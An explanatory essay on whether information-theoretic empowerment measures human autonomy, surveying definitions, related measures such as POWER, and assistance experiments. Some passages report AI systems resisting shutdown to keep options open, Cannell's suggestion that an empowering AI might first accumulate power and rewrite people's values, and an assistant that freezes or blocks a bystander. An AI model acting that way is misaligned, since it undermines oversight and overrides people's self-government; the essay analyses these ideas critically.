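# Does information-theoretic empowerment measure autonomy?

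## What empowerment computes and what philosophers call autonomy

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence the future states of its world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose drive that would give a robot or simulated animal a sensible way to behave when nobody had set it a task. They summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Later researchers trained AI assistants to raise the empowerment of the person they serve, and some describe the result in moral terms. For example, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) write in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment") that their objective "preserves the person's autonomy".

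In philosophy, autonomy usually means self-government, or directing one's life by one's own motives, values and plans. Empowerment, a number computed from actions and outcomes, may not be a good stand-in for this, because the two seem to differ in fairly ordinary cases. Suppose a lawyer with savings and few ties decides, after years of thought, to join a religious order that will assign her a house, a job and a daily timetable. Most people would call the decision hers, although some philosophers hold that she stops being autonomous once she lives under such constraints. Her empowerment almost certainly falls on the day she joins, because her actions then lead to fewer distinct futures. An assistant whose only objective was her empowerment would score better if she stayed a lawyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) states the general point in its opening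 lines, that governing oneself is "no guarantee" of having more options later.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the person is, which doors are open, and where the furniture stands. An *action* is whatever the agent does in one step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes how someone behaves, including their habits and mistakes. The *horizon* is the number of future steps a measure covers.

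*Entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures uncertainty. For a random quantity X whose outcomes have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. *Mutual information* is the amount by which uncertainty about one quantity drops when one learns another:

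I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows A.

In Shannon's theory of communication, a channel takes an input and returns a possibly garbled output. A table of the probabilities of each output given each input describes the channel completely. How much information gets across also depends on how the sender chooses inputs. Someone who transmits the same symbol every time conveys nothing, even over a perfect line. *Channel capacity* doesn't depend on the sender's choices, because it is the largest mutual information between input and output over all possible ways of choosing the input.

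### The definition, worked on a hallway of doors

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a channel. The input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is the reading of the agent's sensor n steps later. The empowerment of an agent in state s is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s),

where the maximum ranges over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. Work on AI assistants generally puts the state of the world where the sensor reading stood.

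A person stands in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room. If the person picks each door with probability 1/4, an onlooker who hasn't seen the choice has 2 bits of uncertainty about which room the person will enter. Seeing the choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the choice and the room is 2 bits. No other way of picking doors gives more, so the person's one-step empowerment is 2 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in any world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach.

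If two of the doors lead to the same room, picking doors evenly gives 1.5 bits, because the shared room comes up half the time. The maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, reached by giving each room a probability of 1/3, so the redundant door adds nothing. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar example in which a robot operates four doors for a person. One door is too small to pass through and another leads to the same place as its neighbor, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the two useful ones.

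Unreliable doors also lower empowerment. Suppose a hallway has two doors, each of which leads to the other door's room one time in ten. If the person picks each door equally often, the uncertainty about the room is 1 bit. Knowing which door they chose still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a 90/10 split, so the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two reliable doors. If there are instead four doors, each equally likely to open onto any of four rooms, the choice of door carries no information about the room. Empowerment is then 0, even though the person could end up in any of the four rooms.

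The random doors show why empowerment measures more than variety. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the mutual information as combining the variety of outcomes with their controllability. H(S) is large when many outcomes are possible, and subtracting H(S | A) removes the variety the agent does not control. Empowerment does not depend on what the rooms contain. A library, a kitchen, an office and a garden give 2 bits, and so do four bare cells, provided each counts as a different state.

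### Potential, knowledge and the modeler's choices

Suppose the person in the first hallway always takes the same door. The mutual information between this behavior and the resulting room is 0 bits, because an onlooker learns nothing from watching, but empowerment stays at 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as the agent's potential to change the world, which in general differs from the change the agent makes. Salge and colleagues add that an empowerment-driven agent does not follow the distribution of actions that maximizes the mutual information. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) call the maximizing behavior a device for scoring the state and point out that the formula has no variable for the person's goal. Two people with the same abilities in the same hallway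 therefore get the same score, whatever they want and however they came to want it.

The word "potential" also covers things that the person has no idea how to do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) raises this problem with its own measure. Some policy would have a reader pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. Empowerment has the same problem. Over a long enough horizon, it counts opening a safe with a six-digit lock as something that both the owner and a burglar who does not know the code can bring about.

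Whoever computes empowerment must make several other choices, including the horizon and what to include in the state. Klyubin and colleagues consider an open grid where an agent can step to any of four neighboring cells or stay put. The agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits at a horizon of one step, 3.70 bits at two and 5.93 bits at five. When they add a box that the agent cannot move, the box blocks some routes, and five-step empowerment falls slightly near it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. But if the agent can push the box and the sensor does not register it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid.

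Definitions of empowerment also differ in whether the agent can use what it learns along the way. The 2005 definition is "open-loop": the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and observes only the outcome at the end. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a "closed-loop" form, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far and the output is the entire path through the states. Their version never gives a lower figure than the original and can give a far higher one. On the open grid, the 5⁵ = 3,125 five-step sequences all trace different paths but end in only 61 cells. The same agent in the same place therefore has 11.6 bits of empowerment when whole paths are counted, compared with 5.93 when only final cells are. A figure in bits is hard to interpret without knowing the horizon, the list of states and the form of the definition used.

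Calculating empowerment is routine for small worlds. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts by weighting all action sequences equally, gives more weight to sequences whose outcomes stand out from the average outcome, and repeats until the empowerment value stops changing. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so researchers have turned to substitutes for the exact calculation in worlds of realistic size.

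### Relatives of empowerment

The simplest substitute for empowerment is the number of states that an agent can reach within n steps, which *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) calls "discrete choice". In a world without chance, the logarithm of such a count is the empowerment, provided that the agent's policy gives every action some probability. The two diverge when chance is involved, so the hallway with random doors has a count of four but an empowerment of zero. The paper also proposes "entropic choice", the entropy of the state n steps ahead under the agent's own policy. This measure accounts for the probabilities but still gives the random doors 2 bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept this because an assistant can estimate the entropy by watching the agent, whereas computing another agent's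 empowerment requires its full list of actions and a simulator of its world.

Du and colleagues needed a substitute for empowerment that was quick enough to run while real people used their system. They simulate random sequences of actions from the current state and take the variance of the final states. The method assumes that noise is weak and roughly equal everywhere. Otherwise, doors that behave randomly would score as well as working ones. Variance also depends on distance, so access to two rooms at opposite ends of a building can score higher than access to four rooms side by side. Even so, the substitute did reasonably well in a grid world where an assistant moved blocks out of a simulated person's way. When the person was trapped in a corner, the assistant succeeded in 99% of trials using the variance and 100% using a sampled logarithmic count of states, but the person took an average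 of 8.79 steps to reach the goal with the variance, compared with 5.24 with the count.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) departs further by dropping the maximum. It defines *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between the person's present action and a later state, computed from how the person and the assistant actually behave. The delay before the later state is random, with a discount factor setting its typical length, and the total adds up this quantity over time, giving later moments less weight. For a single step in the four-door hallway, a person who takes the first door half the time and each of the others one time in six has an effective empowerment of 1.79 bits, while a person who always takes the first door has none. Samples of real behavior are enough to estimate effective empowerment, but the score now depends partly on the person's habits.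 It can rise because a door opens or because the person becomes less predictable in front of the same doors.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. It assigns the key-holder the higher score even if that agent chooses not to leave. By the definition of effective empowerment, this is right only if the key-holder's policy leaves some chance of using the key, because a key the agent would never use adds to empowerment but not to effective empowerment.

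*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to assistants built on language models and moves even further from the 2005 definition. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the person's next action, and when that action is writing the next piece of text, a pre-trained language model can estimate the entropy from how predictable the text is. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts, on the grounds that writing them would give the person little influence over what follows. This upper limit does imply that predictable text has low effective empowerment, but it does not imply that surprising text has high effective empowerment.

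Other measures related to empowerment start from what outcomes might be worth, as does *option value*, the value of keeping an option open while one does not yet know what one will want. Turner and colleagues define one such measure, called POWER. To compute it, one draws a reward function, which assigns a value to every state, from some distribution, then finds the best long-run reward obtainable from the present state and subtracts the reward for the present state itself. One then rescales the result and averages it over all the draws. Suppose the rooms off the hallway are places where one stays for good, and each is worth an independent random amount between 0 and 1. The best of four such rooms is worth 4/5 on average, the best of three 3/4, and a single room 1/2. Four doors that open at random also give 1/2, the same as having no choice.

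Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment as a measure of control for two reasons. It requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and in one of their small example worlds the score alternates forever between odd and even horizons. They also describe two worlds that have equal empowerment at every horizon, even though the agent can choose an intermediate stop independently of its final destination in only one of them. They suggest measuring channel capacity to whole paths as a possible fix, and the closed-loop form that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt is close to that suggestion. The criticism therefore applies more to the 2005 definition than to channel capacity in general. POWER also depends on an arbitrary choice, the distribution of reward functions, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently lopsided distribution can assign the most POWER to a dead end.

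Two more measures come from research on side effects, the damage that an AI agent might do to its surroundings while pursuing a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe them side by side in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Both compare the present state with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its last step. *Relative reachability* is the average loss in how easily the agent could get to each possible state. *Attainable utility preservation* uses a set of reward functions instead, and averages the change in the best score that the agent could obtain on each. It counts gains as well as losses, so it also penalizes the agent for acquiring new abilities. In one of the paper's test worlds, an agent receives a larger penalty on either measure for pushing a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved,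 than for pushing it along a wall. Both measures track what the AI agent itself can reach, and protect a bystander's options only where these overlap with the agent's. This makes them poor candidates for a measure of anybody's autonomy, though they share most of their mathematics with the other measures.

| Measure | What it computes | What it holds fixed | What it averages or maximizes over |
|---|---|---|---|
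| Empowerment, in Klyubin and colleagues | Information from actions to a later state | Starting state, horizon, the way the world responds | Maximum over all distributions of action sequences |
| Count of reachable states, in Franzmeyer and colleagues | Number of states that have any chance of occurring | Starting state, horizon, the agent's policy | No average; each reachable state counts once |
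| Variance of final states, in Du and colleagues | Spread of the states where simulations end | Starting state, horizon | Randomly sampled action sequences |
| Effective empowerment, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Information from actual actions to later states | The policies of the person and the assistant, the discount factor | Average over actual behavior and over time |
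| POWER, in Turner and colleagues | Best attainable long-run reward | Starting state, discount factor | Average over reward functions, with the best policy for each |
| Attainable utility preservation, in Krakovna and colleagues | Change in best attainable reward | Baseline state, set of reward functions | Average over those functions, with the best policy for each |
| Relative reachability, in Krakovna and colleagues | Loss of access to states | Baseline state | Average over all states, with the best policy for each |

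Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a newer measure, goal-attainment power, which is based on how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals.

### Self-government and other senses of "autonomy"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the central sense of autonomy as self-government, which means acting on considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and that others have not simply imposed. Accounts of autonomy usually include competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competency conditions require capacities such as rational thought and self-control, along with freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions often require that a person be able to reflect on a desire and endorse it. Philosophers disagree about nearly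 every detail, including what counts as endorsement and whether it matters how a desire arose, but they commonly distinguish autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some conceptions, with enough resources and power to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person are their own.

Even within moral and political philosophy, "autonomy" has several meanings. Joel Feinberg, as cited in the encyclopedia, lists four: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. An assistant could preserve autonomy in one of these senses but not in another. For example, an assistant that quietly cancels a single foolish purchase leaves its user's capacity for self-government intact but arguably overrides a decision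 the user had a right to make. The debate about empowerment does not concern Kant's "moral autonomy", which is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself.

Engineers apply the word "autonomy" to machines. The ISO standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Other people may set all of these tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply a similar notion to software agents and distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent's autonomy increases as the user's role shrinks from running the work to watching it. Calling an assistant "autonomous" therefore does not mean that it protects anyone's autonomy in the philosophers' sense, and at the highest level it may leave the user very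 little to decide.

A biological sense of autonomy comes closer to empowerment. In research on "enactive" AI, which draws on theories of how living things make sense of their surroundings, an agent has constitutive autonomy if, roughly, it produces and maintains itself as a distinct entity and could fail to. Guckelsberger and Salge argue in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that maximizing empowerment helps an artificial agent meet this requirement. The connection is plausible, since Klyubin and colleagues had already noted that a dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment will therefore tend to keep itself alive. But this doesn't support the claim about people. Klyubin and colleagues meant their measure to apply across species, and one of their examples, according to Salge and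 colleagues, is the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. A bacterium can maintain itself and have more or less influence over its surroundings, but it has no values of its own to live by.

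## The case that empowering people protects their autonomy

People propose empowerment as an objective for assistants that do not know what someone wants, and they rarely claim that its value in bits is the same thing as autonomy. Goals are hard to infer from behavior, and they change, but most are easier to reach when a person has many options. An assistant that increases those options can therefore be useful whatever the goal turns out to be, and it leaves the choice of goal to the person. On this view, the main threat to autonomy is an assistant that guesses someone's goal and acts on the guess.

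Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects so that the person can walk. Carrying the person makes them passive and requires the robot to know where they are going. The robot can clear the hallway without knowing this, and the person remains "the main actor". Du and colleagues hope that this approach will prevent assistants from becoming "overly helpful, but constricting". The example is persuasive because people do object when a helper takes over a task, even if the task gets done.

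### A substitute for the Three Laws of Robotics

In 1942 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed three laws for robots. A robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, it must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) looked for something that would serve a similar purpose without relying on language. They argued that robots don't reliably understand a word such as "harm". Even people disagree about what it means, as court cases show, and in several of Asimov's own stories robots find loopholes in the laws. Salge and Polani also wanted guidelines that would apply in unforeseen situations and help a robot choose among several ways of doing the same job. They considered a kill switch too crude, since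 stopping a robot in the middle of a vital task can hurt someone.

Their replacement is a set of channel capacities. The robot's own empowerment stands in for self-preservation, since a broken robot cannot affect anything. The person's empowerment stands in for safety, because injury and confinement both reduce what a person can do. A third quantity, roughly how much the person's actions influence the robot, stands in for obedience. Computing these quantities requires a model of how actions change the world, but not a definition of harm.

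The stand-in for obedience is the least convincing of the three. Relabeling a channel's outputs does not change its capacity, so a robot that reliably turns left when told to turn right scores as well as one that follows the order. Preferring the obedient robot requires further information about what the person meant. Salge and Polani do not present their measures as a complete account of ethical behavior, and they treat them as secondary to the robot's job.

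They also cite psychological evidence that people care about the kind of influence that empowerment measures. The psychologist Martin Seligman argued in 1975 that people suffer mental health problems when the outcomes of their actions seem random or never vary. In a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. Such findings suggest that having very little influence is bad for people, but they don't show whether someone who already has many options gains anything from having more.

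The argument against relying on language is weaker now that assistants built on language models can take instructions in ordinary sentences and ask what someone means. They no longer have to guess what people want just by watching them. Still, instructions are often ambiguous, and people often haven't decided what they want.

### Why most goals reward having options

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as money, knowledge, health and allies. Cannell infers that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." He argues that an advanced AI would learn to estimate its own power over the future and to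 model other agents anyway. Making it helpful would then mostly require having it maximize people's empowerment instead of its own.

Turner and colleagues, whose POWER measure the previous section described, provide some mathematical support. Imagine a hallway with two doors. The left door opens onto a single room, and the right door opens onto a corridor with three. A person must settle in one of the four rooms for good, and each room is worth an independent random amount. The best room is behind the right door three times in four, so a patient person should take that door under three quarters of the possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move toward places that keep more outcomes available. They meant this as a warning about AI systems, which might resist being switched off for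 the same reason. Cannell turns it into a recommendation for what AI systems should give people.

Cannell states the claim more formally in a reply to a reader. Let V(wₜ) be the value that a person places on the state of the world at time t, P(wₜ) the person's power in that state, and β a discount factor that says how much later times count compared with earlier ones. For a wide class of value functions, he claims,

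best plan for Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗ V(wₜ), as β approaches 1.

In other words, someone who cares enough about the long run will act today much as a pure power-seeker would.

This claim is stronger than what Turner and colleagues proved. In the example with two doors, a quarter of the reward functions favor the left-hand door, however patient the person is. Cannell restricts his claim to complex, realistic environments, where he expects the best long-term plans for nearly all reasonable goals to follow the same path. They plausibly do for a while, since a future surgeon and a future monk both benefit from good health and an education. But their paths separate when they choose a career, and philosophers of autonomy are more interested in that choice than in the years of school before it.

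Cannell also argues from the fact that values change. An AI's model of someone's values will contain errors, and these compound as the values drift, so the model becomes less accurate about what the person will want in the distant future. Power, however, will be useful for most of the things the person might want by then. Parents who save money for a baby reason similarly, which is sensible because they have almost no idea what the child will want at 30. The argument applies less well to adults with settled commitments, especially if they have told the AI what those commitments are.

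Cannell wrote in the essay that the human values furthest from empowerment are also the ones most likely to change or disappear. A reader objected in the comments that these values may matter most, because they determine whether the distant future contains a varied society or something worthless. People want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, the reader added, so an AI that cared only about empowerment would want different things for people than they want for themselves. Cannell answered that evolution had produced all of our complicated values by optimizing something simple, and that a society competing for resources would go on producing variety. That is a prediction about what competition produces, and it doesn't show that people would get the future they would have chosen.

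The same reader asked about two ways an AI could raise a person's later empowerment. It could gather resources on Monday and hand them over on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person into being more power-hungry, so that they would gather more resources themselves. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would find it more effective to produce the wealth itself. That may be true, but it means the person is protected only as long as brainwashing is less effective than the alternatives. Elsewhere in the essay, Cannell accepts that an AI might eventually want to change people's minds, once their minds had become the limit on their empowerment, and suggests that such changes would probably be in their long-term interest. On most accounts of autonomy, people whose values someone else has rewritten without their agreement are no longer governing themselves, even if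 they are better off.

Cannell makes two other concessions. The "almost" in the title refers to short-term wants, such as a good meal, for which he would have the AI learn human values directly. He also expects an AI devoted to empowering others to begin by gathering power for itself, as nearly any capable AI would. People would therefore find it hard to tell from its early behavior whether it was on their side. They would have to rely on it to hand the power over later, although the proposal is supposed to leave them in charge.

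### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested whether an assistant that ignores goals can compete with one that tries to infer them. In the grid world from the previous section, the assistant sees the simulated person and the blocks but not the person's goal. Only the assistant can move the blocks. The goal-inference assistant keeps a list of candidate goals and updates the probability of each as the person moves. A trial fails if the person has not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

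The table gives results from 100 trials in which the person started in the center of the grid with a block on each side. The average number of steps covers only successful trials.

| Assistant | Success | Average steps to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
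| Empowerment, from a sampled count of states | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, from the variance substitute | 100% | 6.71 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the goal by mistake. The person then walked up to the block and stopped, which gave the assistant no further clues, so it never learned of its error. An assistant maximizing empowerment would move the block away, since a block beside the person reduces the places they can go. The gap between the two methods was smaller in trials that began in a corner, where goal inference succeeded 90% of the time when every space was a candidate goal.

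These results support the claim that a confident wrong guess can be worse than no guess. But the person took nearly twice as many steps with the empowerment assistant as with a goal-inference assistant that had the right short list. The test also favored empowerment in two ways. The simulated person could not point, speak or complain, so the goal-inference assistant could not recover from its mistake. And the experimenters chose goals at random, which makes the number of reachable places a good guide to whether the person can reach the one they want. Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer goals accurately, and suggest combining it with goal inference.

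Their second experiment used real people. In the computer game Lunar Lander, a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which most people find very hard. Du and colleagues gave the player an AI copilot that could change the player's commands. The copilot could not see the flags, but it stored the player's last 20 actions, and during training it received a reward for landing between the flags. One version also received a small bonus for empowerment, which the researchers estimated with their variance substitute, using ten simulations at a time.

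The bonus helped some simulated pilots a lot and others not at all. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 30.7% of attempts with the bonus and 8.5% without it. A pilot that tended to repeat its last action succeeded in 37.3% of attempts with the bonus and 38.4% without it. Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each version without knowing how the two differed, and the researchers varied the order to cancel out the effects of practice. The players' average success rate rose from 17% without the bonus to 33% with it, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001).

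The participants' questionnaire answers were less clear. On a seven-point scale for whether they had sufficient control over the lander, they gave an average of 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The p-value was 0.025, but the questionnaire had seven such items, and testing many items makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. Du and colleagues multiplied the p-value by seven to correct for this, and the result, 0.175, was not significant. Only the item on whether the copilot had made parts of the task easier remained significant. Participants also tended to agree that the copilot with the bonus "often overrode useful controls", giving it 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.35 for the other copilot. They commented that the copilot with the bonus kept the lander steadier but left them with less control of the side thrusters.

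This is good evidence that the bonus helped people land and weaker evidence that it gave them more control. The copilot had already learned that the aim was to land at the flags, so the study did not test assistance that is neutral about goals. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to hover instead of landing. The bonus measured how far the lander could travel under random commands, which doesn't separate the player's influence from the copilot's because both fly the same lander. The questionnaire's autonomy items covered control and too much or too little help. None covered whether people were acting on their own values, which would be hard to ask about a spacecraft in a game.

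### Learning which actions matter

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports that the variance method fails in more complicated grid worlds. With five or more blocks, rather than the original two, an assistant using it did worse than one that moved at random. The paper instead estimates effective empowerment from records of what the person did and what happened afterwards.

The method trains neural networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Each real pair consists of a situation and a state that later followed from it, and the mismatched pairs combine the same situations with states from other records. One network sees the person's action and another does not. After enough training, the score from the first network reflects how probable the later state is, given the person's action, compared with how common that state is overall. The score from the second reflects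 the same comparison without the action. Subtracting one from the other leaves, apart from a constant,

log [ P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation) ],

and the average of this quantity is the mutual information between the action and the later state. For someone choosing evenly among four working doors, the ratio is 1 to 1/4, and its logarithm is the same 2 bits as before. If all the doors are locked, knowing the action changes nothing and the logarithm is 0. The assistant receives this quantity as its reward and learns by trial and error to bring about situations in which the person's actions make a difference.

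The researchers tested the method on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. An AI trained to imitate human play took the person's role. The table shows the average scores.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Variance method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
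| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment performed best in all three kitchen layouts. Its margin over reward inference is less impressive than it looks, because reward inference did worse than a random assistant in two layouts and only slightly better in the third. The random assistant is the more useful comparison, and effective empowerment improved on it by 21% to 40%.

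One episode fits the claim about autonomy better than the scores do. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the trained assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although topping up a second, nearly full pot would have been the obvious way to finish a dish. By following its partner's lead, the assistant gave the partner's choice of pot more effect, as one might want from a helper who respects other people's decisions.

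### A guarantee and its assumptions

The same paper also proves a theorem connecting effective empowerment with people getting what they want. Suppose one draws a person's reward function at random. The person then chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, and a number β says how steeply. When β is large, the person nearly always picks the best action, and when it is near zero, the person acts almost at random. Let J be the average reward the person obtains over all the draws, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E be effective empowerment. If the discount factor is close enough to 1,

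√E ≤ (β/e) J, which is the same as J ≥ (e/β) √E,

where e is about 2.718. The theorem therefore puts a floor under the average reward, and the floor rises with effective empowerment. If β is 10 and E is 1 (in units based on natural logarithms), the average reward is at least 0.27. If E is 4, it is at least 0.54.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that effective empowerment cannot exceed the information that a person's present actions carry about their goal. Over a very long horizon, the direct effect of any single action fades, so present actions carry information about the distant future only because the goal shapes both. The second step limits the information that actions carry about the goal. Someone who chooses in the way described reveals a goal only to the extent that some actions are worth more to them than others, and the difference in worth cannot exceed the reward they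 can expect.

A floor is a fairly weak guarantee. If the average reward is 0.6 and the floor is 0.3, an assistant could raise the floor to 0.4 while the average fell to 0.5, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also doesn't specify how close to 1 the discount factor must be. The experiments used 0.9, which puts most of the weight on roughly the next ten to twenty steps.

The assumption about goals matters more. The theorem assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of value among the states is equally likely, so on average no state is worth more than any other. Real goals aren't distributed this way. There are a huge number of ways to arrange the contents of a kitchen, and people want very few of them. According to the paper, other distributions require a correction to the objective that gives more weight to states people are more likely to want. But to apply it, an assistant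 must know something about what people want, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even with a realistic distribution of goals, the result would hold only on average. An assistant could do well across a population and still fail the lawyer who wants to join a religious order, because her goal is rare and most other people's goals benefit from the options she wants to give up. The argument from convergent goals has the same gap, because "options serve most goals" describes a collection of possible people and autonomy belongs to each person individually.

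The theorem's other main assumption is that a person with unlimited time could reach every state. The proof uses this assumption to show that the effect of each action eventually fades, but the effects of irreversible actions don't fade. A grid world that resets after every game satisfies the assumption automatically, whereas human lives don't, because people die, age, spend their savings and make promises. The paper describes this practical difficulty with the example of having a child, a choice that reduces a family's options but that no assistant should obstruct. The guarantee is therefore least reliable for large, permanent decisions, which people have the most reason to want to make themselves.

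### Who else loses options

All of this work concerns one person and one assistant, though *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises the question of whose empowerment to maximize. It also points out that someone could reverse the sign of the objective to handicap political opponents. In 2025, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* showed that bystanders can lose empowerment even when no one intends harm. Other researchers were applying effective empowerment to assistants built on language models that same year.

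The study used 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and another to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in the 100 grids for each set of abilities.

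| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighboring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighboring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one grid, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed several toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot.

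The comparison between the two objectives partly favors empowerment. The difference was small enough to be chance when the assistant could only move neighboring boxes, but it was large for the more capable assistants. The researchers suggest that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's options already assumed that the bystander would move at random. However, the 27% figure may make the empowerment assistant look better than it is, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander too, which probably lowered the standard of comparison in those grids.

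The researchers also trained the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 grids where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum weighted the two people equally, and the researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to put first. An assistant with one user can let that user judge what matters, but when two people need the same corridor, someone has to decide whose options count for more, and comparing how many bits each would gain is not enough to decide that.

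## The case that empowerment measures freedom of choice, one condition of autonomy

A more modest defense is that empowerment measures one condition of autonomy. Joseph Raz gave an influential list of the conditions in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarizes them as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which for Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation. If empowerment were a good measure of the range of options, an assistant that increased empowerment would support that condition of autonomy, and other safeguards could protect the other two.

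Empowerment has little to do with the mental abilities on Raz's list. The philosopher Nicolas Côté imagines two people, Regina and Willy, who have exactly the same options. Regina reliably resists temptation and does what she has decided to do, while Willy nearly always gives in to momentary urges. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) explains that the usual measures of freedom must rate them as equally free. Their empowerment is also equal, because it doesn't depend on how they behave. Effective empowerment does depend on behavior, but it is zero for anyone whose next action is certain, whether because of strong resolve or a lack of it.

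Raz used two imaginary people to show what an inadequate range of options looks like. The Man in the Pit will spend the rest of his life in a pit. He has enough food and is not in pain, but he can hardly move, and he can decide only whether to eat or sleep now or later and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, so she never does or thinks about anything else. Raz concluded that neither is autonomous, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's all concern survival. He thought an adequate range must include varied options, with both minor choices and choices that shape a life.

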